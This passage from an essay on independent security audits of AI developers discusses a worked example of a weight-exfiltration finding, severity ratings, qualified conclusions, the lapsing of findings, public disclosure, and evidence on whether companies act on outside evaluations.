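| Consequence | Anyone in control of the backup server could copy the 1 TB weight file in about two and a quarter hours. A key on the server opens the weight store. |
| Cause | Engineers connected the server without adding it to the inventory, so nobody applied the limit or the alert. |
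| Limits of the evidence | The tester started with control of the server. Network logs go back only 30 days, so the auditor cannot rule out earlier copying. |
| Correction | The developer closed the link and replaced the key on 9 March. It reopened the link with a limit and an alert on 6 April. New machines now need an inventory entry before they can join the network. |
| Retest | On 20 April a second tester tried this link and six other routes. None exceeded the limit, every attempt raised an alert within 25 minutes, and the old key no longer worked. |

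Without the entry on limits, a customer might think an outsider had broken in from the internet, and the developer might assume that nobody had ever misused the link.

**Severity.** The auditor should agree on a severity scale before testing starts. For theft of model weights, the scale could depend on how many more controls would have to fail for the theft to succeed. From the agreed starting point, a finding would be critical if no other control had to fail, high if one did, and moderate if several did. The auditor also has to consider findings together, as ISAE 3000 requires for uncorrected errors. An engineer's excessive permissions and a missing alert might each be moderate, but together they could let that engineer take the weights undetected.

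Repairing a weakness should change its status but not its severity rating. If the auditor downgraded the backup link to "low" after the repair, readers of the report would not learn that the developer had been open to theft for months. It is more honest to report "one critical finding, corrected and retested" than "no critical findings".

The contract should reserve time to retest repairs, because they may take longer than the audit. In a three-week visit such as METR and Redwood's to OpenAI, the testers may leave before engineers have repaired anything. If a repair was not retested, the report should call it "reported by the developer". ISAE 3000 treats such statements by management as necessary, but not as enough evidence on their own.

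### A conclusion with limits

An accountant who finds a problem can give a "qualified" conclusion, which approves everything "except for" that problem. Under ISAE 3000, accountants can do this only if the problem's effects are not too serious and widespread. Otherwise, they give an adverse conclusion or, if evidence is missing, decline to give a conclusion.

The "except for" form suits accounts better than weights. If a retailer cannot document the stock in one of its fifty shops, its accounts may still be useful. But "the weights are secure, except for the copy at the cloud host" is of little use, because anyone who steals that copy has the weights. If the scope leaves out a complete copy of the weights, the auditor should decline to give an overall conclusion and report separately on what the testers examined.

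For the invented developer, the conclusion might read:

> The auditor examined the weight store, the training cluster and the 400 serving nodes from 1 March to 28 May. On 9 March the developer did not meet its criterion for data leaving the weight store, because one route had no limit or alert. On 20 April it met this criterion on all seven routes tested. Testers who started with an ordinary engineer's account tried for eight weeks to obtain a copy of the weights and did not succeed. The auditor did not test the copy of the weights stored at the cloud host, so it draws no conclusion about the developer's wider claim that its weights are protected against crime syndicates and dishonest employees. This report does not cover attacks by states or changes made after the tests.

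The contract should forbid the developer from summarising the audit's conclusion without stating its limits, because the developer's marketing staff would probably prefer a claim such as "an independent audit confirmed our industry-leading security". Vague wording by the auditor is just as bad. ISAE 3000 gives "in substantial compliance" as an example of language that can mislead, because readers cannot tell from it which requirements the company failed to meet.

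### When a conclusion expires

An auditor who examines a process under ISAE 3000 draws no conclusion about whether it will keep working. Readers tend to assume it will, but at an AI developer that assumption can become false within weeks.

A small calculation shows how quickly. Suppose the invented developer changes its network every week, and each change has a 1 per cent chance of opening a new path to the weights. The chance that a year of changes opens none is 0.99 multiplied by itself 52 times, or about 59 per cent. If the auditor put the chance of an existing path at 31 per cent after the clean test, the chance that at least one exists a year later is:

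1 − (0.69 × 0.59) ≈ 59 per cent

This is almost exactly where the auditor started, so the reassurance from the annual test would be gone by the time of the next one. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and a developer that also removes old paths would do better. But the benefit of a clean test clearly fades, and fades faster at a company that changes its systems often.

Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. They would match the checks to the speed of change: yearly or half-yearly reviews for slow matters such as governance, a review after each major release or incident, and automated monitoring for settings that change daily. The invented developer's conclusion could lapse, for the system concerned, when any of these happens:

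- Engineers open a new route out of the weight store, or a new place receives a copy of the weights.
- The developer changes who can approve copies or who holds the encryption keys.
- The serving nodes move to different inference software.
- The developer starts to store a compact version of the model, which a thief could copy out in a quarter of the time.
- Twelve months pass.

The developer should have to report these events to the auditor, who can then repeat only the affected tests. A public page could list each conclusion as current, lapsed or under review. Customers would learn more from this page than from a certificate that expires in three years.

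### What to publish

A full report on a developer's weaknesses would be very valuable to a thief, so the public version has to leave things out. Most of what readers need to judge the evidence would be of little help to an attacker:

- the claim, the attacker category and the assurance level
- who carried out the audit, who paid, and how many person-weeks the testers worked
- where the testers started and whether they reached their objective
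- what was outside the scope
- the number of findings at each severity, and how many the developer has corrected and the testers have retested
- whether the developer removed anything, and whether the removal affects the conclusion

The auditor should leave network addresses, software versions, the names of people who approve access, and exact alert settings out of the public version. An attacker who learned that an alert starts at 100 gigabytes would send 90 to avoid triggering it. The public version can report results instead, such as "A complete copy would take more than a week by any tested route." This is more useful to customers than the transfer speed limit and gives a thief less help.

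Some details become safe to publish later. While the backup link is open, the auditor should not mention it outside the company. After the retest, the public report could state that "one backup route lacked a transfer limit and an alert". It would also help other developers to read a short description of the cause, a server missing from the inventory, since any of them might have the same problem.

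The scope is the hardest item to report. Saying that nobody tested the cloud host points thieves towards it. But a serious attacker would probably consider the host anyway, and customers can't otherwise learn that the audit left out a complete copy of the weights. The public report can state that "one external storage location" was outside the scope without naming the company.

### Do audits reward box-ticking?

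Critics of audits argue that companies learn to pass them without becoming more secure. Auditors have limited time and prefer evidence that is easy to read, so developers put their effort into producing it. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, admit that it is easy to examine what is most legible instead of what matters most for risk.

In a well-documented payment-card experiment by Rahaman and colleagues, all six scanning companies certified a flawed shop. If a flawed company is as likely to be certified as a sound one, the 60 per cent chance of a usable path in the earlier calculation stays at 60 per cent after certification. One test shop cannot establish that card certificates are generally worthless, but the result does show that a pass can be little evidence of security.

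Other cases, such as those of the American hospitals and defence contractors that wrongly attested to their own security, are better evidence for independent checks than against them, because outside auditors discovered the problems.

The best reply to the critics is that audits become box-ticking when a company can meet their criteria without being secure. A company can meet the criterion "The company has a policy on data transfers" just by writing a policy, but it can meet "A tester cannot get this file out of the building's network at more than 10 megabits per second" only by preventing such a transfer. Checklists are still a good way to notice some failings, such as the defence contractors' lack of multifactor authentication.

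Trials can also become routine. If the tester always sends a 50-gigabyte file of random data on a Tuesday, the developer may become good at detecting only that. The auditor should vary the tests and keep their details secret. Auditors also need testing, and Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" to do it. Such a body could plant weaknesses at a willing company and publish how many each audit firm found.

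The criticism is therefore fair when a company offers a certificate as proof of security, but much weaker when an audit includes test attacks. Neither side has data on whether audited AI developers have fewer models stolen.

### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Even an excellent finding protects nothing until the developer acts on it. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, examined how AI companies had responded to outsiders. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. They narrowed the 1,120 findings in these reports in two steps:

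1. They classed 211 as adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.
2. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand.

The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 per cent. To count, a response had to be a definite measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding. The researchers documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, or 19 per cent, and only one case involved binding action.

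The study covers evaluations of frontier models, not audits of the networks that hold the weights, so its figure does not measure the share of security weaknesses that AI companies leave open. It also counts only public responses and cannot distinguish a company that quietly fixed a problem from one that ignored it. This matters even more for security, where companies have good reason to keep repairs quiet. A developer may also be reluctant to ignore a tester who has just copied its dummy weight file, because the danger to its own property is obvious.

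The counts are closely linked to the case for auditing, because Stephen Casper, the first author listed, also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. They are still the best available evidence on the subject, and they show that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company has acted. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, like those in food, drug and transport regulation.

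An audit contract can include much of this even if no law requires it. The hypothetical developer could agree to answer every finding in writing within 30 days, and either to correct it or to have a named executive accept the risk. It would start fixing critical findings immediately. Each quarter, the auditor could publish how many findings are open, corrected and retested, while keeping the details secret. If the developer didn't close the backup link, its customers would see a critical finding still open three months later and could ask why.
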